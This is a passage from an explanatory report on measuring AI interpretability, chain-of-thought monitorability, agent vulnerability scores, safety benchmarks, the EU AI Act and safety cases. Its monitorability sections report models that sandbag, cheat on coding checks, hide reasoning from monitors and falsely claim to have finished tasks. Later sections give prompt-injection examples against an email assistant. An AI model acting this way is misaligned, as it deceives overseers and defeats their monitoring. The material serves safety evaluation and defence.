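The interpretable models that did well on tables started with meaningful columns, such as a patient's age. Emails and photographs have no such columns. A single one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image is almost useless for telling whether the image shows a cat, and the word "fine" in an email may mean approval, annoyance or a penalty. A model for this kind of data has to learn its own features, which people may be unable to interpret.

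An interpretable model may make more mistakes than a black box. Even if it is equally accurate, it may need far more computation to train or run, or people may need days of work to understand even a small part of it. People often confuse these three drawbacks. A study that reports only accuracy can't show whether a model requires a lot of computation or human effort.

### Star ratings from product reviews

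Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, measured how much accuracy is lost to interpretability on a simple language task, predicting an Amazon review's star rating from its text. They used 40,000 reviews from four product categories, split equally among the five star ratings, so a random guess is right 20% of the time.

The easiest model to follow was VADER, a fixed list of words and rules that scores a text as positive or negative. The hardest was BERT, an early language model, in a version already trained to rate product reviews. In between were four classifiers that learned from the reviews, ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network. These classifiers need numbers as input, so the researchers tried three ways of converting the text:

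- Counting the words.
- TF-IDF, which counts words but gives rare ones more weight.
- Word2Vec, which represents each word by a list of learned numbers.

They also tried giving each classifier BERT's rating as an extra input, which made 26 models in all.

To place the models on a scale, 20 experts ranked each from 1 (easiest) to 5 for simplicity, transparency and explainability. If $s$, $t$ and $e$ are a model's average ranks and $P$ is its number of parameters, its score is

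$$0.2\left(\frac{s}{s_{\max}}+\frac{t}{t_{\max}}+\frac{e}{e_{\max}}\right)+0.4\,\frac{P}{P_{\max}}$$

A higher score means a *less* interpretable model. The score of a model with several parts is the sum of the parts' scores. Word counts have a fixed score of 0.25, TF-IDF 0.50 and Word2Vec 0.75. The table shows VADER, BERT and the models that used TF-IDF, with each model's accuracy averaged over the four categories.

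| Model | Score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | 0.20 | 28.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 | 50.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.85 | 47.7% |
| Support vector machine | 0.95 | 50.7% |
| BERT | 1.00 | 54.6% |
| Neural network | 1.07 | 50.8% |
| Logistic regression with BERT's rating | 1.72 | 55.4% |
| Naive Bayes with BERT's rating | 1.85 | 43.9% |
| Support vector machine with BERT's rating | 1.95 | 54.2% |
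| Neural network with BERT's rating | 2.07 | 50.4% |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that accuracy generally improves as interpretability falls, but with many exceptions. For example, BERT's rating made logistic regression more accurate and naive Bayes less accurate. Replacing TF-IDF with the less interpretable Word2Vec lowered the average accuracy of logistic regression from 50.5% to 44.7% and that of naive Bayes from 47.7% to 31.6%. Naive Bayes assumes that its inputs are independent, and Atrey and colleagues suspect that Word2Vec's numbers violate this assumption.

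The general trend is also weaker evidence of a trade-off than it looks. The largest gap, 22 points, is between VADER and logistic regression, which the experts found about equally easy to follow. VADER probably did badly because its rules are meant for social media posts, while logistic regression learned from the reviews. Among the classifiers trained on the same reviews, logistic regression was only 0.3 points behind the neural network. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 3,000 reviews per category. That would give each percentage a margin of error of nearly two points, so the two classifiers are practically tied.

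BERT's four-point lead over logistic regression is more convincing, but BERT was also pretrained on other text, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability.

The score rates BERT as more interpretable than the neural network, although few people would find BERT easier to follow. The neural network has 67,845 parameters and BERT has 183.7 million, so the parameter term adds about 0.00015 to the network's score and 0.4 to BERT's. The network's total is still higher because the score also adds 0.50 for its use of TF-IDF, but nothing for BERT's far more obscure way of turning words into numbers.

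### Predicting through named concepts

The model with the highest average accuracy in this study put a readable layer, logistic regression, on top of a black box's output. *Concept bottleneck models* do something similar in a more systematic way. They first score the input on concepts that people have named, then predict the answer from those scores alone:

$$\text{input}\ \longrightarrow\ \text{concept scores}\ \longrightarrow\ \text{answer}$$

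Suppose an email assistant marks a message as urgent if a weighted sum of three concept scores exceeds 2.5. The weight is 2 for "mentions a deadline" and 1 each for "comes from a customer" and "asks for a reply". A message that scores 0.9, 1.0 and 0.2 has a total of 3.0, so it is marked as urgent. If the user sees that the "deadline" is only the end of a sale, they can set that score to zero, which lowers the total to 1.2 and removes the urgent label.

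*Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024) introduces a method for adding a concept layer to any pretrained language model, and reports that the resulting models match the accuracy of standard black boxes on several datasets. A later version of this work, *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024), reports that its models are competitive with black boxes at classifying text and sometimes beat them. It also extends the method to generating text, where users can adjust individual concepts to steer what the model writes.

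Interpretability therefore seems to reduce accuracy by close to zero in text classification. This is not very surprising, because only the last step is interpretable. A black box still determines whether an email "mentions a deadline", and a reviewer can't see how. The concept scores may also not measure what their names suggest. In the 2024 test of whether the explanations were faithful to the model, their average rating was 1.39 times that of a random baseline, which is better than chance but only weak evidence of faithfulness.

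A list of concepts can also be incomplete. If none of the email assistant's concepts covers threats, a message that threatens legal action may get a low total. The model can sometimes compensate by encoding extra information in the exact values of the scores, which improves accuracy but makes the scores misleading. This problem is known as *concept leakage*.

*Chat-CBM* (2025) prevents leakage by passing the concepts as words to a language model, which chooses the answer. This was more accurate than the usual weighted sum, and it lets users correct the model in plain language. But each prediction needs more compute, and the language model has less information to use when the list of concepts is incomplete. The method also uses another language model for the one step that a person could otherwise check by hand.

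The survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the literature on trade-offs between interpretability and accuracy in language models as scarce.

### Removing most of a model's connections

A more ambitious approach is to make the whole network readable. In an ordinary (*dense*) language model, each neuron is connected to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) describes small language models trained at OpenAI with almost all of these connections missing.

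Each connection has a weight, and a weight of zero means there is no connection. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, whether positive or negative, and set the others to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually lowered the share of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, they kept about one weight in 1,000.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in the programming language Python, the only kind of text their models had learned. In one, the model must close a piece of quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they did the following:

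1. They froze some of the network's nodes, such as neurons, at their average values, so that these nodes no longer carried information about the particular input.
2. They searched for the smallest set of unfrozen nodes that could still do the task to a fixed standard, a loss of 0.15. This corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.
3. They counted the connections between the remaining nodes, which form the *circuit* for that task.

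A model's score is the geometric mean of its circuit sizes. If one task needs 10 connections and another needs 1,000, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505. A single large circuit therefore affects the score less than it would affect an ordinary average, which also makes it easy to overlook.

The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that was equally good at predicting Python code. The search for circuits sometimes leaves unnecessary nodes in place, so a measured circuit's size is only an upper bound on that of the smallest one, much as an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the search works less well on dense models, the true ratio is below 16.

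In a network of fixed size, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code, which is the familiar trade-off between interpretability and capability. If the network grows while the number of remaining connections stays the same, the circuits get smaller and the model predicts code better. Doubling a network's width roughly quadruples the number of possible connections. With the same number remaining, each neuron has half as many connections on average, which makes it easier to follow, and training can place those connections in far more ways.

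A developer can avoid losing capability by using a larger sparse network, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, for both training and use, as dense models of similar capability. If a dense model cost $1 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

Better software could reduce this inefficiency but not eliminate it. Graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for this work do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered among zeros, so they don't form solid blocks. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to reach the capabilities of leading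 models.

Their results also come from very small models. Keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains unsolved. The researchers hope eventually to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

### Reading a circuit

The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. Later in the network, a component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit still did the task when the researchers froze everything else, and the model did badly when they removed only the circuit.

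Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to make a mistake, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar capability.

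This is the best example here of what interpretability can do for security. The researchers found the attack by understanding the model, without trying thousands of inputs, and it worked on models they hadn't interpreted. But each circuit took them roughly a day of work to interpret, and they interpreted only three, chosen because they seemed simple. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

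The human effort needed to trace a circuit may also grow faster than the circuit's size. The components of the quotation mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone could plausibly trace it without knowing in advance what it does. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and some components that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace this circuit without examples of the task. A reviewer checking for hidden misconduct wouldn't have such examples, because they wouldn't know what form the misconduct took.

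A small circuit can also be an incomplete explanation. Freezing a node at its average is a fairly lenient test of whether it matters. A stricter test, *causal scrubbing*, replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's value with values it takes on other texts and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. The researchers found this test much harder to satisfy, and their circuits don't fully pass it.

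A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), examined a smaller unit, the single weight, in OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a dense model with about 70 million parameters. It found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights in the sparse models could be interpreted individually, a far larger share than in the dense ones. The paper also counts the missing connections as trivially interpretable. In a model that keeps one weight in 1,000, that alone would make 99.9% of the weights interpretable, so the share of *surviving* weights is more informative.

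Developers would save a great deal of compute if they could use sparse models to explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models together with *bridges*, which translate between the internal signals of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other type. A second experiment, on a different task, had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary but suggest training a sparse model to explain only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, instead of everything the dense model does.

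### Measuring how readable a model's reasoning is

A chain of thought is much easier to read than a circuit, already exists, and covers complex behaviour. It is a weaker form of interpretability, however, because it is text the model produces, not the computation itself. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from competing developers and outside institutes, describes monitoring chains of thought as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety.

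*Monitorability* is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its visible reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 tests of it. The observer, or *monitor*, is usually another language model, and the tests are of three kinds:

- In *intervention* tests, the researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor must find evidence in the reasoning that the hint had an influence.
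- In *process* tests, the model solves a problem that experts believe can be solved only with certain theorems. The monitor must find one of them in the reasoning.
- In *outcome* tests, the researchers can establish what the model did without reading its reasoning. If an impossible programming task passes all its checks, for example, the model must have cheated, and the monitor must notice.

The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the *true negative rate*, the share of innocent cases that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags every case scores 0.

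Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, explain why they didn't use a common measure such as F1, the score used in the comparison of 90 tabular datasets. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of the cases with misbehavior and 99% of those without it. If half the cases involve misbehavior, its F1 is 0.99. If only 1% do, half of its alarms are false and its F1 falls to about 0.66, although neither the monitor nor the reasoning has become worse. The product of the two rates is 0.98 both times, so it allows a fairer comparison between models that misbehave at different rates.

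The process tests are an exception, because a wrong answer doesn't show that the model used none of the theorems. Guan and colleagues therefore set the true negative rate to 1 for these tests. A monitor that always reported a valid theorem would then get a perfect score, so they also checked their monitors on separate examples they wrote by hand.

They found that most leading reasoning models of 2025 were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that saw the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. However, all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have favoured OpenAI's models over its competitors'.

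The tests can detect at least crude attempts to hide reasoning. When Guan and colleagues rewarded a model for making its reasoning uninformative, the model first wrote much less and later sometimes wrote only filler, such as the word "Weasel", and its score fell sharply. When they instead penalised it for mentioning three specific topics, including cheating, its score fell slightly in only one of the 13 tests. A developer with a narrower set of tests could easily have missed that drop.

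A falling monitorability score can also be misleading. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined a test of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly. The score had seemed to fall late in training because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was looking for reasons behind wrong answers that were genuine mistakes. The researchers now use one part of their samples to check that an intervention had a real effect and the other part to measure monitorability. With this correction, they had too few valid cases late in training to report a score.

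*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) measures roughly how readable a model's reasoning is. A language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning (*legibility*) and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer (*coverage*). Several leading models did well on both. But a fluent and complete argument can still leave out the model's real motive, and Emmons and colleagues say that their method doesn't replace tests against deliberately evasive models.

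### When the written reasoning isn't the real reasoning

A language model computes its answers through internal activations, and its chain of thought records only part of that computation. For example, a hint may influence a model's answer without appearing in the plausible derivation it writes. A larger model can do more computation per word, so it may need to write out fewer steps.

Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability doesn't require complete faithfulness. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication and leaves the step 2 × 2 = 4 out of its written reasoning. Any monitor that knows basic arithmetic can still follow the reasoning.

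Omissions from a model's reasoning are more serious when the behaviour is simple. Guan and colleagues gave models tasks that were impossible because a tool or essential information was missing, then checked whether the models lied about having finished. In some cases the reasoning contained no trace of the lie. Complicated sabotage requires planning, which a model may need to do in writing, but a model can falsely claim to have finished a task without planning anything. The email assistant that omits three deleted messages from its summary would be an example.

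Follow-up questions can recover some of the missing information. Monitorability improved when the researchers asked models, for example, whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor the new reasoning. It improved less when the monitor saw only the models' answers, which suggests that the models disclosed more in their reasoning than in their answers to the user.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning a less faithful record of its computation. If a developer punishes a model for writing that it will cheat, the model may learn to keep cheating without writing that it will. OpenAI therefore tries to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought. In two of its large training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability, but OpenAI cautions that much larger runs might.

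### The monitorability tax

Keeping reasoning readable can require more compute or reduce capability, a trade-off OpenAI calls the *monitorability tax*. To study it, the researchers trained a family of models whose initial training compute varied by a factor of about 100. They tested each model on science, mathematics and programming questions at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for a long time could often match a large model that reasoned briefly, and the small model's reasoning was easier to monitor.

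With made-up numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Option | Questions answered correctly | Compute per question | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 70% | 1 cent | 0.4 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 70% | 4 cents | 0.8 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 73% | 4 cents | 0.6 |

The small model costs three cents more per question than the large model that reasons briefly, and is no less accurate. When both models have the same budget, the small one is three percentage points less accurate. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra cost and the lost accuracy, so a figure for the tax is ambiguous unless the comparison is stated.

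OpenAI describes the loss of capability as small, but it trained each model only once and one was a clear outlier, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the result. The comparison also leaves out how long users wait for an answer and how much compute the monitor uses. Monitoring takes little human effort because a model reads the reasoning, but the developer then has to trust that model's account unless people check a sample of the reasoning.

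According to Guan and colleagues, OpenAI will report monitorability results in the system cards of its future leading reasoning models, as long as such monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. If a new model is harder to monitor, a developer could accept the monitorability tax and switch to a smaller model that reasons for longer, but only for tasks the smaller model can do.

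## Composite scores, process measures and legal requirements

A company choosing an email assistant may have an attack success rate, a misconduct rate and a monitorability score for each product, all from different tests. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) observes that nothing yet connects the research on reward hacking, unpredictable customer-support agents and models that use forbidden tools. To choose a product, the company may still want a single score, evidence about how the developer works, or a legal standard the product must meet.

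### OWASP's severity score for agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security nonprofit, publishes the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which scores one flaw in one agent from 0 to 10. The current version is 0.8, from March 2026, which Huang (2026) announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

The assessor begins with the flaw's score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software. They then rate the agent on ten factors, each 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full). The factors include acting without human approval, access to powerful tools, long-term memory and the ability to modify itself. The final score is

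$$\text{AIVSS}=\Big[B+(10-B)\times\frac{F}{10}\times T\Big]\times M$$

- $B$ is the CVSS score.
- $F$ is the sum of the ten ratings.
- $T$ is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if neither does. The default is 0.97.
- $M$ is 1 if protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong and tested. The default is 1.

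A score of 9 or more is Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, and anything lower is Low.

Suppose a hidden instruction can make the email assistant forward invoices, and this flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0. The assistant gets 1 point each for acting without approval, taking instructions in ordinary language and having long-term memory. Four other factors are partly present and add 2 points in total, so $F=5$.

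| Situation | Calculation | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant as described | 6.0 + 4.0 × 0.5 × 0.97 | 7.9 | High |
| User approves every action | 6.0 + 4.0 × 0.4 × 0.97 | 7.6 | High |
| Partial protections | 7.94 × 0.83 | 6.6 | Medium |
| Strong protections | 7.94 × 0.67 | 5.3 | Medium |

Requiring the user's approval lowers the score by only 0.3, although a user who checks every recipient could stop the attack. An assessor might also count the approval step as a protection, which would lower the score much further.

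For highly autonomous agents, the score depends little on the severity of the flaw. With $F=8$ and the default settings, the formula reduces to $7.76+0.224B$, so even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 gets 7.8, which is High. In OWASP's first eight worked examples, three of the CVSS scores are Critical, three are High and two are Medium. After the adjustment, seven are Critical and the other is 8.9. OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equivalent, so a security team with these eight flaws would learn little about which to fix first.

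The factor for protections has the opposite effect. Strong protections multiply the score by 0.67, so no flaw can score above 6.7 or be rated High or Critical. With strong protections, OWASP's first example would fall from 9.9 to 6.6, below its CVSS score of 9.4, even though OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their protections work.

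### Arithmetic with ordinal ratings

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are *ordinal*, meaning they rank flaws but the distance between two scores has no fixed meaning. It therefore tells users not to average the scores. But the AIVSS formula itself adds up ten ratings that are also ordinal.

Nothing about the labels "absent", "partial" and "full" makes partial exactly half of full. An assessor could replace 0.5 with 0.2 and keep the same order. Suppose one agent is partial on all ten factors, while another is full on four and lacks the other six. Each has a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0:

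| Value of "partial" | Agent partial on ten factors | Agent full on four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 (High) | 6.9 (Medium) |
| 0.2 | 6.0 (Medium) | 6.9 (Medium) |

The same agents are now ranked in a different order. A sum of ordinal ratings can still be useful as a rough checklist, but the ranking it produces may reflect the numbers chosen for the ratings more than the systems.

An earlier draft of AIVSS had a further problem because it multiplied its ratings. According to Precize's *AIVSS Scoring System for OWASP*, it rated nine properties, including data sensitivity, robustness and ethical implications, and applied a multiplier for the model's complexity. Starlog points out that one low rating greatly reduces the result. If all nine ratings are 0.9, their product is 0.9^9, or about 0.39. If the rating for ethical implications is 0.2 instead, the product falls to about 0.09. A system that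 could leak a company's trade secrets would lose more than three quarters of its score because the leak raised few ethical questions. The complexity multiplier can't correct this, because it raises both products by the same proportion.

Multiplying does make sense for the probabilities of steps that must all happen. If 50% of malicious emails pass the spam filter and the assistant follows the instructions in 10% of those, the attack works 5% of the time. Data sensitivity and ethical implications aren't steps in an attack, so the product of their scores can't be read as a probability.

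### What the benchmarks cover

Test results could replace some of an assessor's judgement, but many benchmarks have similar weaknesses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by the kind of risk they test:

| What the benchmark tests | Number |
|---|---|
| Known risks, with predefined tests | 170 (81%) |
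| New forms of risks that people already anticipate | 33 |
| Known machine-learning problems that safety tests usually ignore | 5 |
| Risks that nobody foresaw | 2 |

A fixed list of known attacks is useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old flaw, but it is weak evidence of security against attackers who go beyond the list. Only 72 of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

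Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Such a rate doesn't show how often the tested situation arises in practice. Suppose two companies use the same assistant, which obeys 2% of malicious emails. If one email in 10,000 is malicious at the first company and one in 1,000 at the second, a million emails will lead to about two successful attacks at the first and about 20 at the second.

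A pass-or-fail rate also gives a rude sentence the same weight as working malware. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard benchmark that focuses on a jailbreak's outcome and impact. This might help with disputes like the one over Fable 5, where Anthropic replied that some of the supposedly harmful output was already public. The companies would still have to agree on how much worse one outcome is than another.

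A second review covered more than 440 benchmarks, including tests of general abilities such as reasoning. Quinn's *Security Experts Uncover Major Flaws in Hundreds of AI Benchmarks* reports that around half of them aimed to measure an abstract idea without clearly defining it, and that only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Without such methods, a reader may mistake a chance difference in scores for progress.

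### Measuring how a developer works

BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (May 2026) goes further, arguing that no benchmark score can establish that an AI system is secure. The security writer Bruce Schneier called it a "good report" in *On AI Security* (2026).

The first of BIML's two main reasons is that benchmarks don't work even for capabilities, because models may have seen the published questions and the tests measure narrow performance. BIML cites UC Berkeley research that found eight prominent agent benchmarks could be exploited to get nearly perfect scores without completing a single task. This shows that the benchmarks' scoring is insecure, but not that every published score is wrong. Evaluators can check for cheating by reading the records of a test, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

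The second reason is that security is an *emergent* property, meaning that it belongs to a whole system and not to its parts. An email assistant and a shared calendar may each be secure, but together they leak information if the assistant copies details from private messages into calendar entries that outsiders can read. A benchmark that tests only the language model can't detect this leak.

This is a strong argument against judging a product by its model's score. Security may still be measurable, because testers can attack the whole assistant with its calendar connected. A car's stopping distance also depends on the whole car, and engineers measure it routinely. The harder problem, even when testing whole systems, is that attackers look for conditions the testers didn't try.

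BIML proposes learning from software security. It compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998, when people focused on one common flaw, the buffer overflow, and on hiring testers to break into finished programs. The field later added reviews of code and system design, then began measuring how companies develop software.

The best-known measure of this kind is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM). Interviewers ask a company which of more than 100 security activities it carries out, such as reviewing designs for weaknesses, and compare the answers with those of other companies. BIML thinks a similar approach will probably work for AI. Meanwhile, it recommends using good assurance processes and cleaning up the data models learn from.

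Versions for AI already exist. UVCyber's *AISec Program Assessment* uses confidential interviews to score an organisation against 64 activities. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has a maturity model with twelve categories and five levels. Its *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* states that the model does not measure any single AI project.

A good process doesn't prove that a product is secure, since a company could review every design and still miss the calendar leak. Failed attacks don't prove security either, so it is more useful to ask how much evidence each provides. Suppose that 10 of 100 developers with good processes release a product with a serious flaw, compared with 30 of 100 developers without them. A buyer could then estimate the risk as two thirds lower for a developer with a good process.

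These numbers are made up, and real ones would be hard to get. BSIMM records what companies do, but that alone doesn't show which activities prevent breaches. Comparing breach rates could give the wrong answer, because companies with better monitoring discover more of their own breaches, and companies that attract more attackers have more reason to invest in security.

A process score can also become a target. A company that wants credit for design reviews can hold short ones that never change a design. UVCyber says it measures what teams do rather than what they claim, but interviews still rely largely on what people report.

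Process evidence can stay relevant for longer than a benchmark score. If the developer replaces the model next month, the old attack success rate no longer describes the product, but the developer's practices have probably changed much less. A buyer therefore has reason to want both test results for the current product and evidence that the developer will test the next version and fix the problems it finds.

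### The EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires some of these properties in *high-risk* AI systems, which include tools for filtering job applications and assessing people's credit. An ordinary email assistant probably isn't high-risk, but it could be if a vendor sold it to employers for sorting applications.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. The Act uses "robustness" mainly for resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and covers most of what this report calls adversarial robustness under cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and tampering with training data or pretrained components.

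The article sets no minimum score, such as 70% robust accuracy for a classifier under a specified threat model. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use, and the European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A single threshold would make little sense for systems as different as credit scoring and medical diagnosis, but without one, a provider has a lot of freedom to choose a test on which its system scores well.

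Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately, but it does not require the model itself to be interpretable. If a hiring tool gives an applicant 72 out of 100, the employer needs to know what the number means, how accurate it is and when to distrust it. Clear instructions might provide this even if nobody can follow the model's workings. The Act therefore doesn't force every provider to give up accuracy for an interpretable model.

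The instructions must also cover the levels of robustness and cybersecurity the provider tested for, and foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. A useful entry would state the threat model, the number of attack attempts, and who or what judged whether they succeeded. No metric for interpretable output has comparable standing, but a provider could test whether employers who have read the instructions can tell which scores to distrust.

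Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. If a provider follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has officially recognised, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing standards for the Act, but it has taken longer than planned. International standards already describe how to measure classifiers' performance and neural networks' robustness (ISO/IEC TS 4213 and the ISO/IEC 24029 series), but following them doesn't by itself create this legal presumption.

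The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. They were originally due to start applying in August 2026 and August 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date is for uses such as hiring and credit, and the August 2028 date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

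Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties, including adversarial testing. They can use a code of practice to show compliance. As NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) notes, the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in real conditions. Evaluation awareness makes this especially hard to demonstrate.

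### What the international network agreed

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that the network had agreed on principles about objectives, transparency and reproducibility by February 2026. In July it completed its first best-practice guidance, for outside evaluators who run automated tests of language models.

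Under the guidance, evaluators should decide why they are testing, define exactly what they want to measure, and justify their choice of benchmark. They should also check whether models already score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them, and whether the questions may have been in the training data.

For comparisons between models, NAAIMES recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders. The prompts need not be the same, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. However, even the same grader can make errors that favour one model, as Chouldechova and colleagues showed. NAAIMES tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, which would reveal this bias if they did it separately for each model.

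The members have agreed on guidance for running the simpler tests, mostly of capability. It excludes tests of safeguards, agents, and how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it leaves out jailbreak rates, prompt injection and staged misconduct. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), further work will pay particular attention to agents.

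UK AISI also describes advice from France's evaluation institute that testers with limited resources should first establish what decision their work will inform and what result would change that decision.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. It starts from the decision about whether to use the system that way. Regulators in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long required safety cases. Metrics are one kind of evidence in them, alongside proofs, design documents and records of how the developer works.

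Suppose a company wants to connect the email assistant to its payroll mailbox. The main claim might be that this will lead to less than one fraudulent payment every two years. The company could support it with four smaller claims:

- Instructions in an email can't add steps to the assistant's plan. The evidence is a proof about the design, as with CaMeL.
- Attackers who try to change the details of a payment rarely succeed. The evidence is a test with no successes in 129 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 2.3%.
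- About 40 such attackers will try each year. The evidence is the company's own mail records.
- Staff stop 80% of fraudulent payments before the money leaves. The evidence is a series of drills.

The expected number of fraudulent payments is then at most 40 × 0.023 × 0.2, or about 0.18 a year, roughly one every five years. These numbers can be multiplied because they are rates, not ordinal ratings. The company can also see which assumptions matter most. If real attackers are better than the testers and succeed 20% of the time, the expected number rises to 1.6 a year and the main claim fails. If staff stop only 20% of the payments that fool the assistant, because the same tricks fool people, the expected number is about 0.74 a year, which is also too high.

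A composite score would hide these assumptions, while a safety case gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge. The reviewer might ask whether the 129 scenarios included payroll, or whether staff had advance warning of the drills. The company also has to revise the case when the model changes or monitoring reveals a new kind of attack.

A safety case can still be badly wrong if its writers assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had generally assumed it was safe and had missed serious dangers. A company could guard against this by paying someone outside the project to look for fraudulent emails that its own argument doesn't cover.
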